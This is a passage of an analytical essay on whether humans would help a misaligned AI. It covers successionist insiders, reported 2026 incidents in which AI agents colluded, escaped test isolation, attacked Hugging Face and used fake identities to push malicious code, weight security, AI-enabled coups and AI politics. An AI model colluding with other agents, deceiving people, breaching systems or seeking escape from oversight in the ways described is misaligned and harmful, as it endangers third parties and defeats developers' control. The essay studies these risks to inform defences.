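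It is less clear how he left. TechIssuesToday reports that xAI fired him over his posts. According to PUPUWEB, another minor site, Musk replied to the news of his departure, "Philosophical disagreements." That could describe a resignation almost as well as a dismissal, and Musk didn't explain the disagreement. TechIssuesToday adds that xAI had clashed with another engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, over social media posts that February, and that De Kraker resigned. xAI may therefore have objected to the publicity as much as to his views.

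Both sites deserve some caution. TechIssuesToday says Reddit users cited "a supposed 10%" of AI researchers who think human extinction might be acceptable. PUPUWEB's article describes the same figure as "a reported minority". Neither names a survey, and nobody seems to have published one.

If Druggan lost his job because of his posts, he lost about as much as Lemoine did. But Lemoine predicted his dismissal and kept going, whereas Druggan may have thought he was just having an argument online. A sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity when the person saw it coming. Druggan's conduct was public advocacy. He had a successionist's motives and worked at a company that builds advanced models, but nothing on either site suggests that he leaked anything, weakened a safeguard or helped a model escape. One case proves little, but he is a real example of a successionist inside an AI company who,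 as far as we know, went no further than posting.

### Levandowski's church

Anthony Levandowski, a pioneer of self-driving cars, was working for Google in 2015 when he founded Way of the Future, a church for an AI that didn't exist yet. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes the church's US tax filing, which gave its focus as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI.

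The church's own description of its purpose sounds less like submission. HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes the church as seeking a "peaceful and respectful transition" in who is in charge of the planet, from people to "people + 'machines'". The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, a critical essay, describes this as a transfer of power from humans to machines, with Levandowski at the helm. But the church's wording keeps people in charge alongside the machines, which is closer to sharing power than to giving it up. A member who took the word "peaceful" seriously would also have a reason to oppose an AI that tried to take over by force.

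The church closed after a few years, and Levandowski revived it in 2023. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* reports his claim that "a couple thousand people" were coming together in it to build a spiritual connection with AI. Fudzilla reports that he now described the church as a way for people to understand the technology and influence how companies build it. Many people who want to keep AI under human control would describe their own organisations the same way.

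Founding a church is public advocacy, and it seems to have brought him little trouble beyond some paperwork and ridicule. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and Donald Trump later pardoned him. Gizmodo and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) both mention the case alongside the church, but neither suggests that one led to the other. The secrets concerned self-driving cars, and people have long stolen commercial secrets for ordinary business reasons. The theft shows that an AI engineer may betray an employer, but we can't infer from it whether he would do so for an AI.

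The church's worship could matter more once there is a model that members might take for the promised Godhead. A believer might then obey that model against its developers' wishes, and might not ask for much evidence first. There are no reports of a church member doing this.

### Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the only one of the four who gave an AI money. The AI was Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account, created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. On 9 July 2024, after some public negotiation, Andreessen told the bot that its terms were acceptable and offered it a "one-time grant" of $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* says he appeared amused.

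Three months later an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it. The currency had reached a value of $300 million by the time Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed the affair in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from their own firm. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that the bot did not create the currency, and that Ayrey admitted it was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion, though many people took the affair as the story of an AI that made itself rich.

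Andreessen gave the AI $50,000 with its owner's consent, so he wasn't taking its side against anybody. The gift is weak evidence of his convictions too, because $50,000 to a person with a billion dollars is like $5 to a person with $100,000. He also got a good story out of it, which his firm used for a podcast.

The episode does show that a chatbot can raise a large sum from a stranger just by being entertaining. A misaligned AI could use money to rent computers or pay people who didn't care about its cause. Its donors wouldn't need to be successionists, or even know they were helping a misaligned AI.

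| Person | Conduct | Stated motive | Cost | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | Published conversations and introduced LaMDA to a lawyer | LaMDA was a person whose consent mattered | His job, which he expected to lose | Active help, for an AI not known to be misaligned |
| Druggan | Posted in favour of a worthy successor | Moral importance doesn't depend on DNA | Reportedly his job | Public advocacy |
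| Levandowski | Founded a church | A peaceful transition to shared control | Little | Public advocacy |
| Andreessen | Gave $50,000 in bitcoin | A "one-time grant", made with apparent amusement | Trivial for him | Active help, with the owner's consent |

Lemoine, who gave up the most to help an AI, wanted it to be treated decently. The man with the clearest successionist views only talked. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since we know about them largely because journalists found them entertaining. Still, anyone trying to identify future helpers by their successionist opinions would probably have missed Lemoine.

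### Did anyone help the agents of 2026?

None of these four men dealt with an AI that was fighting its developers. In the summer of 2026, some AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked outside organisations without permission. The reports on these incidents are the first place one might expect to find a human accomplice.

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents meant to work alone found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and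 that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others.

The agents were trying to pass a test. According to an early account in Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. On either account, they were not trying to free themselves or replace anyone, so a successionist who knew this would have had little reason to support them.

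OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", but it also describes a failure by people whose job was to notice such behavior. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the agents built another after the tests resumed.

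OpenAI's account suggests that one group of staff knew something that another group needed, which happens in most large organisations. Nothing in it implies that anyone wanted the agents to succeed. Deliberately ignoring such a warning would be collaboration, but from outside, an employee who did so out of sympathy would look much the same as a busy one who misunderstood it.

The independent investigators were not looking for such a person. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mostly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. Their scope did not include how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. Records like these might well reveal an employee who had talked to the agents and encouraged them, but probably not one who had closed an alert and said nothing.

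The agents found many helpers without recruiting any humans. More than half of those on the message board joined the attack, some after recognising that it went beyond their assigned task. A human recruit might report the plan or demand money, and couldn't work around the clock. An AI that can enlist hundreds of other AIs may need people only for things software can't do, such as approving a request that requires a manager's signature.

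#### The student and the fake reviewers

In one other incident, an AI agent put real pressure on people outside the company that made it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

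In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source program. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second false identity to back itself up. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He checked the code again, partly with Claude, the AI model family that includes Mythos 5, and confirmed that he had been right. The program's maintainer rejected the change.

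Demir's good judgment is weak evidence of whether people would side with an AI, because he didn't know he was arguing with one. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that he told Reuters, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me." If the maintainer had believed the false reviewers and accepted the code, he would have been the agent's victim, not its collaborator. AISI also can't yet say when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

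Anthropic later called the agent's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The follow-up investigations published that October still found no evidence of real-world harm.

An AI that needs a favour can get it from more people by lying than by asking for sympathy, because a lie can work whatever they think about succession. But a deceived person usually stops helping after discovering the truth, as the maintainer surely would have, while a committed sympathiser might carry on and help hide what the AI did. An AI planning something that takes months might therefore have more use for sympathisers than these agents did, since their tasks lasted days at most.

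Anthropic has also disclosed four other incidents from 2026, in which its models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic again describes a mistake by people. It says it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet. The company scanned its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found none as serious. It was searching for agents that had reached the internet, so it wouldn't necessarily have found a person who had helped one.

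None of the organisations involved appears to have identified anyone who knowingly helped the agents. People made the incidents possible through errors and through choices that later looked unwise, such as AISI's decision to allow internet access, but they were not trying to help the agents.

### What the absence of collaborators can tell us

No collaborators have come to light, but this is only limited reassurance, because hardly anyone has been asked to collaborate and so we can't tell how people would respond. The agents of 2026 cooperated with other agents and lied to humans, but the published accounts describe none that openly asked a person to take its side.

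Even if misaligned AIs had already asked a modest number of insiders for help, we could easily have heard of no helpers while 5% of insiders were willing, which would be an alarming rate. Suppose the AIs had secretly asked 20 insiders, each with a 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that none agreed would be about 36%. If each helper had only a 50% chance of having been discovered by now, the chance that we would know of none would rise to about 60%.

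Exposing a spy can take decades. Historians identified the atomic spy Oscar Seborer more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos, and the Hugging Face break-in happened only months ago. Someone who had helped an AI would have good reason to keep quiet, unlike Lemoine, who wanted the public to know what he had done and why.

The evidence about volunteers is slightly better. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, and an employee who wanted to help a model could volunteer at any time. Thousands of people, some of them presumably successionists, have worked closely with advanced models for several years, and we know of none who secretly offered to help one against its developers. That suggests such offers are rare, or at least that they have rarely led to anything noticeable. But until recently, models could do little with a volunteer's help. A chatbot like LaMDA could not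 have planned an escape or made use of an accomplice, so some people who would help a more capable model may have had no reason to volunteer.

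## Why might an insider's sympathy matter more than the public's?

An engineer and a schoolteacher may feel equally sorry for a model that its developers are about to delete. The teacher can sign a petition, but the engineer may be one of the people whose approval the company needs before anyone can copy the model, or one of those who would notice if it copied itself. While a misaligned AI is still on the company's computers, her help could be more useful to it than widespread public sympathy.

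### What insiders can affect

Only insiders hold the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) reports that GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, whereas somebody who already has a model's weights can run it cheaply, without restrictions or monitoring. RAND was concerned with theft, but a misaligned model would cause a similar problem if its weights left the company, because the developers could no longer retrain it or switch it off.

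Insiders also help decide what a company trains its models to do, how it tests them, what managers hear about an incident, whether work stops afterwards and what governments learn. For each area, the table gives an example of lawful influence and an example of a deliberate failure to act. The failures would count as collaboration only if the employee had a duty to act and knew the AI was misaligned.

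| Area | Lawful influence | Deliberate failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Argue for publishing them | Ignore a sign that a copy is leaving |
| Training aims | Propose that models should be free to refuse retraining | Say nothing about a goal the company has rejected |
| Safety tests | Argue for shorter tests | Leave a bad result out of the summary |
| Incident reports | Argue that an incident was minor | Fail to pass on a warning |
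| Pauses | Recommend an early restart | Keep quiet about a known fault |
| Advice to governments | Argue against strict rules | Omit a danger that officials have asked about |

Most of the lawful examples are ordinary parts of office work, but they can have large effects. Suppose a successionist persuades her company that its next model should be free to refuse retraining. When the model refuses, it is doing what its developers intended, even if its users and everyone else would object. She could do more for AI succession by winning that argument than a junior colleague could by breaking the rules.

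*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. By the employees' account, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, and OpenAI added no safeguards. Nobody suggests that the executives sympathised with the models, but an executive who did could have sent the same reply, and it would have looked like commercial impatience.

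OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume research. After the attack, it let some research restart under stricter rules for isolating AI systems from the internet and held other work until it had made further changes. A manager who wanted the models running again could have pressed for an earlier restart and given good business reasons.

Governments depend on insiders too, because officials have few ways to check a company's account of a model that nobody outside has used. Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review would make it harder for one sympathetic employee to keep a danger out of the reports.

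### The people at the top

Some insiders have far more influence than others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the people most likely to use AI to seize a country are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The danger, which Alexander saw in military AIs, is that a leader served by obedient machines would no longer need anyone's agreement. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a post that gives his own views and not OpenAI's, Ball calls the concentration of power the largest and most serious long-run risk from AI.

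Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces his staff with AIs that obey only him, and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, until secretly loyal systems are running a country's weapons. No other human would need to know, so no employee could warn the public.

A leader who staged such a coup would want power for himself and would not think of himself as siding with an AI. But he might be helping a misaligned AI without knowing it. Forethought considers a coup run with AIs that only pretend to be loyal, and thinks it might well succeed until the AIs took power themselves. An ambitious executive might therefore be more useful to a misaligned AI than a sincere successionist, because the executive already has the authority and the AI would only have to promise him what he wants.

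Forethought wants AI companies to have security that works even against senior executives, and to share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. This is in tension with RAND's advice to cut the number of people who can access the weights. If only ten people have access, fewer people could help a misaligned AI, but fewer could also object to what the others do. A company could get much of the benefit of both approaches by giving very few people access to the weights and letting many more, including some outsiders, see how those people use them.

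### What developers have said about insiders

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND sets out five levels of security, and the third is the lowest meant to stop insiders. At that level, a company stores its model weights centrally, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying harder, monitors sensitive work and requires more than one person to authorise it.

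The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND also considered only the theft or copying of weights, so a company could follow all of this advice and still employ somebody who leaves a bad result out of a safety report.

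In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was using more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, quotes the company's safety policy, in which Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope.

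Anthropic's later aims are broader. In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists sabotage and manipulation of its models alongside theft, and says it wants to prevent the models' dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". These threats are closer to what a sympathiser might do, since she need not steal anything.

OpenAI has discussed insiders mostly in connection with spying. In October 2026 the FBI arrested one of its engineers for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI responded that its security programme covers threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. OpenAI had found no sign that the engineer took any model weights.

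Some current and former OpenAI employees are less confident about its security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, says that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive research elsewhere, under strict controls. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's third security level, but the employees' complaints suggest that this is too high for some parts of OpenAI.

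### If 1,000 people had access

Suppose 1,000 employees have access that a misaligned AI could use. As in the invented group of 100,000 people, one in ten holds some extreme view, one in 1,000 overall will act, and holders are ten times as likely to act as the rest. Each of the 100 holders then has about a 0.526% chance of acting, and each of the other 900 has about a 0.0526% chance. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody acts is:

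0.99474<sup>100</sup> × 0.999474<sup>900</sup> ≈ 0.590 × 0.623 ≈ 0.367

So the chance that at least one person acts is about 63%. The chance that at least one of the 100 holders acts is about 41%, and for the other 900 it is about 38%. (These add up to more than 63% because sometimes both groups would include somebody who acts.)

The same calculation would give 63% for 1,000 schoolteachers. But a teacher who decided to help the AI could give it almost nothing, whereas one engineer might be enough.

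Suppose the company finds and dismisses everyone who holds the view. The chance that somebody helps the AI falls from 63% to 38%, which is a real improvement but still a large risk. The company would also lose a tenth of the people it trusted, and there is a 59% chance that none of them would ever have helped the AI.

It could do much better by changing what one person can do.

| Measure | Chance that the AI gets the help it needs |
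|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Dismiss all 100 holders | 38% |
| Dismiss them and hire 100 people who don't hold the view | 41% |
| Cut access to 50 people, five of them holders | 5% |
| Require two people, who can choose each other | 26% |
| Require two people, paired at random | 0.05% |

Limiting access to 50 people reduces the risk to 5% without asking anyone what they believe. Requiring two people to act together helps less if they can choose each other. The 26% is the chance that at least two of the 1,000 are willing, which is the risk only if they find each other. If the company divides its staff at random into 500 pairs, the chance that both members of a given pair are willing is about one in a million, and the chance that this is true of at least one pair is about one in 2,000.

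Real colleagues are less reliable than this. If they approved one request in ten without looking at it, a single willing person would often be enough, and the risk would rise to about 10%. A rule about approvals also doesn't stop people from failing to act. The company could address that by sending each serious alert to two people in different teams, so that both would have to ignore it for it to be missed.

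The assumption of independence matters most for the rule requiring two people. Employees might all learn at once that the company is about to delete a model they like. Friends might talk each other into helping, or the AI might introduce two people who had separately told it they were sympathetic. If willing people come in clusters but are no more common overall, a company is less likely to have any, but one that does is more likely to have several. Random pairing across teams would still help, because close friends would seldom approve each other's requests.

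The case for screening staff for successionist views depends on how strongly those views predict collaboration with a misaligned AI. If 2% of staff held them and were twice as likely as others to collaborate, dismissing them all would reduce the risk only from 63% to 62%. If 10% held them and were 100 times as likely to collaborate, dismissing them all would reduce it from 63% to 8%. Nobody has measured this ratio for successionists, but research on political radicals gives little reason to expect one as high as 100.

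### Policing opinions or limiting access

The calculation made screening look more effective than it would be, because it assumed that the company could identify everyone who held the view. In practice the company would have to ask employees, read what they had written or listen to their colleagues. The employees most willing to deceive their employer for an AI would also be the most willing to lie on a questionnaire. Los Alamos employed both Fuchs and Hall despite its security checks. A company that screened for successionism might catch mainly people who were open about it, such as Michael Druggan, who posted his views under his own name.

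Dismissing employees for sympathizing with AI would teach their colleagues to keep quiet. Managers could no longer learn from ordinary conversation that someone was becoming attached to a model, and staff might hesitate to report that a model seemed distressed for fear of looking sympathetic. American law generally bars employers from dismissing people for their religion, so a company that fired members of Levandowski's church for their faith might end up in court.

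Screening by belief can easily turn into screening by group. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that some Trump administration officials regard Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. As with the 100 holders, even if a few of these employees were spies, nearly all of those under suspicion would have done nothing wrong.

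A company can reasonably respond when an employee says she would let a particular model escape, because she has told it how she would do her job. Saying that AI may deserve to inherit the Earth only expresses an opinion about the future, and general attitudes predict behaviour much less well than attitudes to specific acts. It would be fair to move the employee to other work while someone finds out whether she meant it, and the company should treat a colleague who says he would let the model escape for money the same way.

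Rules about access also have drawbacks. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. AI companies have kept some of the openness of university research, partly to attract good staff. That openness also makes staff more likely to notice mistakes in one another's work and better able to expose a chief executive who is misusing the company's models, the threat Forethought fears most.

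A company can also enforce such rules in ways that frighten people. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They denied mishandling anything and warned in an open letter that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". OpenAI said in a memo that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but a safety researcher who is unsure which documents they are allowed to open might decide not to look into something suspicious.

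RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company can't lock up its know-how the way it can lock up a model's weights, because much of it is in people's heads and some of it can be shared in a brief conversation. An employee who had lost access to a model could therefore still give good advice to people trying to rescue it.

Even so, general rules seem clearly preferable to tests of belief. In the example they reduce the danger far more, and they also cover the employee who acts for money, out of pity or by mistake. They are also fairer, provided that they apply to executives and that staff know the rules and can appeal. Requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights, for instance, doesn't single out any employee as a suspect.

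### Why insiders might matter less

AI companies have far fewer employees than a country has voters, and they monitor those employees. A company can log what its staff do with its models, which no government in a free country could do for millions of voters. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI has fitted fingerprint readers in its offices, and Mint reports that the company trains staff to recognise recruiters. In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, a stranger brings a child to a playground and makes small talk about work.

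OpenAI found the recording device two days after the engineer allegedly planted it, and surveillance footage showed him in a room he was not cleared to enter. His lawyer told Mint that the allegations were "wholly out of character". Prosecutors have charged him only with illegal recording, and nothing in the reports suggests that he cared whether AI should succeed humanity.

Other insiders have gone unnoticed for much longer. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) cites an indictment alleging that a Google engineer began stealing AI secrets in 2021. The FBI did not arrest him until March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Brandon Pugh, a policy expert at the R Street Institute, told Axios that guarding against every insider is close to impossible. Companies also don't always prioritize this. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing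 Software Theft* relays a report that OpenAI had dismissed some of the people whose job was to prevent such thefts.

An AI may also come to need insiders less. If AI systems write most of a company's code, run its safety tests and read its security alerts, a misaligned one might get the help it needs from other AIs, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The remaining employees' sympathies would make little difference if they merely approved whatever the AIs recommended. But if the company kept a few people who could stop the system, each of them would matter more than any engineer does today, and the AI would have a stronger reason to win them over.

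The public has the advantage of numbers. If 2% of adults in the United States sympathised with AIs, that would be about five million people, more than enough to affect an election or a company's profits. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users did nothing wrong, and GPT-4o had not escaped OpenAI's control. But a misaligned AI with millions of devoted users could have some protection from deletion before its developers discovered that it was misaligned.

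Insiders can act quickly and in secret, while voters and customers are slower but can keep up pressure for years. An AI that had already escaped might get little more help from sympathizers inside the company. It would need people outside willing to rent it computers, and perhaps politicians willing to leave it alone.

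## Will politics divide into pro-AI and anti-AI camps?

An escaped AI would find outside help most easily if a large political movement were already on its side. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, has predicted since 1989 that such a movement will arise, and he expects its conflict with its opponents to lead to a war that kills billions. American politics became bitter over AI in 2026, but hardly anyone was arguing about whether machines should replace humans.

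### De Garis's forecast

In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), de Garis argued that brain-like computers would create the main political issue of the coming century. He developed the idea in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and condensed it in a later paper of the same title. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine with mental powers vastly greater than ours. De Garis estimates in *The Artilect War* that a human brain handles about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, and that an asteroid-sized artilect could handle 10<sup>52</sup>.

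Some of his technical predictions were wrong. He expected handheld devices to store a bit on every atom by about 2020, and he thought engineers would need neuroscience to make machines as intelligent as people. Engineers have got most of the way there by training large neural networks on text, without first working out how the brain produces intelligence. But his political forecast depends on how intelligent the machines become, not on how they work.

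De Garis divides humanity into three camps. The *Cosmists* want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. The *Terrans* want to stop them, because an artilect might decide that humans are pests and wipe us out. The *Cyborgs* hope to become artilects themselves by adding artificial parts to their brains.

The Cyborgs resemble the people Torres describes who want to become posthuman. The Cosmists are close to AI successionists, though a Cosmist only has to think that artilects are worth the risk of human extinction, and need not want it to happen. De Garis calls himself "highly ambivalent", and when he wrote the paper he was directing a Chinese project to build an artificial brain.

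He expects the war to come late this century, in roughly these steps:

1. Robots and other products with artificial brains get cleverer every year, and the industry that makes them becomes the world's largest.
2. People notice and start to ask whether there should be a limit on machine intelligence.
3. Political parties form around the three camps.
4. Alarm turns to panic. Opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.
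5. The Terrans realise that they will lose if they wait until artilects exist. They seize control of a world government and start to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs.
6. The Cosmists have seen this coming and fight back.
7. The weapons of the time are so powerful that billions die.

The first two steps look right so far, although the products that alarm people are mostly chatbots and software agents. For the third, de Garis relies partly on votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out by them, and they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. But people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, and it is easy to raise a hand for the more exciting answer. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million could also vote yes without being willing to sacrifice anybody.

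The fifth step is much weaker. If the Terrans controlled a world government, they could ban artilects, close the factories and imprison anyone who broke the law. They would need to kill millions of people only if the Cosmists could build an artilect in secret and nothing else would stop them. De Garis also expects China and the United States to race each other to build intelligent soldiers. While that rivalry lasts, there may be no world government for the Terrans to seize, and its end would remove one of the main pressures to build artilects.

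The sixth step requires the Cosmists to have an army. De Garis thinks defence ministries will become strongholds of Cosmism because neither country can let the other get ahead. But generals who want better robot soldiers want obedient ones, so they would not want a godlike AI that might ignore their orders.

De Garis projects the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). If 75 million people died in the Second World War, the toll rose 75-fold in the 130 years after 1815. Another 75-fold rise would give about 5.6 billion deaths by 2075 and nearly 13 billion by 2100, which is more people than the United Nations expects to be alive then. But three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A war fought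 with nuclear or biological weapons might still kill billions, whatever started it.

De Garis seems to have once imagined a less bloody outcome. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, describes a Wired interview in which de Garis expected the Cosmists to escape an Earth dominated by Terrans. Finney compares this with Hans Moravec's suggestion that AIs in space might leave the Earth alone for a while.

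### Later forecasts

More recent writers have expected people to divide over how to treat AIs before they divide over who should rule. In November 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Birch warned of "social ruptures" between people who believe that some AIs are sentient and people who don't. He thought the believers would see the skeptics as cruel, and the skeptics would see the believers as deluded. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AIs which merely seemed conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to avoid building such AIs.

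Much less has to happen for these forecasts to come true than for de Garis's. A chatbot had already convinced Blake Lemoine that it was a person, and people can argue about AI rights without anyone building an asteroid-sized computer. Neither man predicted a war, and people who want AIs to have rights may firmly oppose letting them rule.

De Garis's picture has also found a populist audience. In *Countdown to Gigadeath*, joebot attacks "a few tech geeks" for trying to create digital gods, and writes that on some days we seem to be heading for a race war between cyborgs and "legacy humans". joebot is expressing a mood more than making a prediction, but the piece shows that a writer can use de Garis's camps to rally people against the industry.

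### What Americans argued about in 2026

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing AI down, and his main reason is China. In May he cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. He later signed an order setting up a voluntary collaboration with AI companies. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, two days after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Congress was divided and had done little.

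On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day he announced a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One purpose of the internal controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

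Trump wants the most powerful AI in the world, and in November he called AI "almost completely good", as Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. But his position would disappoint a Cosmist, because he wants America to own that AI, and his administration has asked companies to make sure it follows instructions.

Spending on that month's midterm elections was divided similarly. Leading the Future, a group of campaign committees, favours light regulation, and its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which favours stricter regulation, received half of its first $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First's founders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who told Daniel Faggella's symposium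 that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies. Its best-known victory was the Democratic primary defeat of Alex Bores, who had drafted New York's AI law. NDTV Profit calls both groups "unabashed promoters of AI". They disagree mainly about whether a national law should override state rules. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* also puts this dispute at the centre of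 the campaign.

Voters had other worries, and forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Democrats in Texas and Ohio won partly by campaigning on unease about these centres. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, said the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". He called the result an early tremor of a much bigger earthquake, predicting a political conflict over who profits from AI.

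Some politicians did talk about extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, attacked technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that their own products could kill us all. His opponents reply that the danger is exaggerated or that losing to China would be worse, not that extinction would be acceptable. This is the biggest difference between American politics and de Garis's forecast. His two camps agree that artilects might kill everyone and disagree about whether to take the chance. In 2026 the two sides disagreed mostly about how large the danger was, so better evidence could have changed people's minds. If an AI killed thousands of people tomorrow, many supporters of light regulation would probably want stricter rules, but a committed Cosmist might not.

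Wanting AI quickly is therefore weak evidence that someone wants AI to succeed us. Trump, Andreessen and the effective accelerationist Guillaume Verdon could oppose the same safety law for different reasons.

The dispute also doesn't follow party lines closely. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, publicly supported state regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. The parties may be moving apart, now that Democrats have won by attacking the industry and a Republican president praises AI. But AI can't divide a country very deeply while other issues matter more to voters. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*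 (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decided their votes.

### Builders who want brakes

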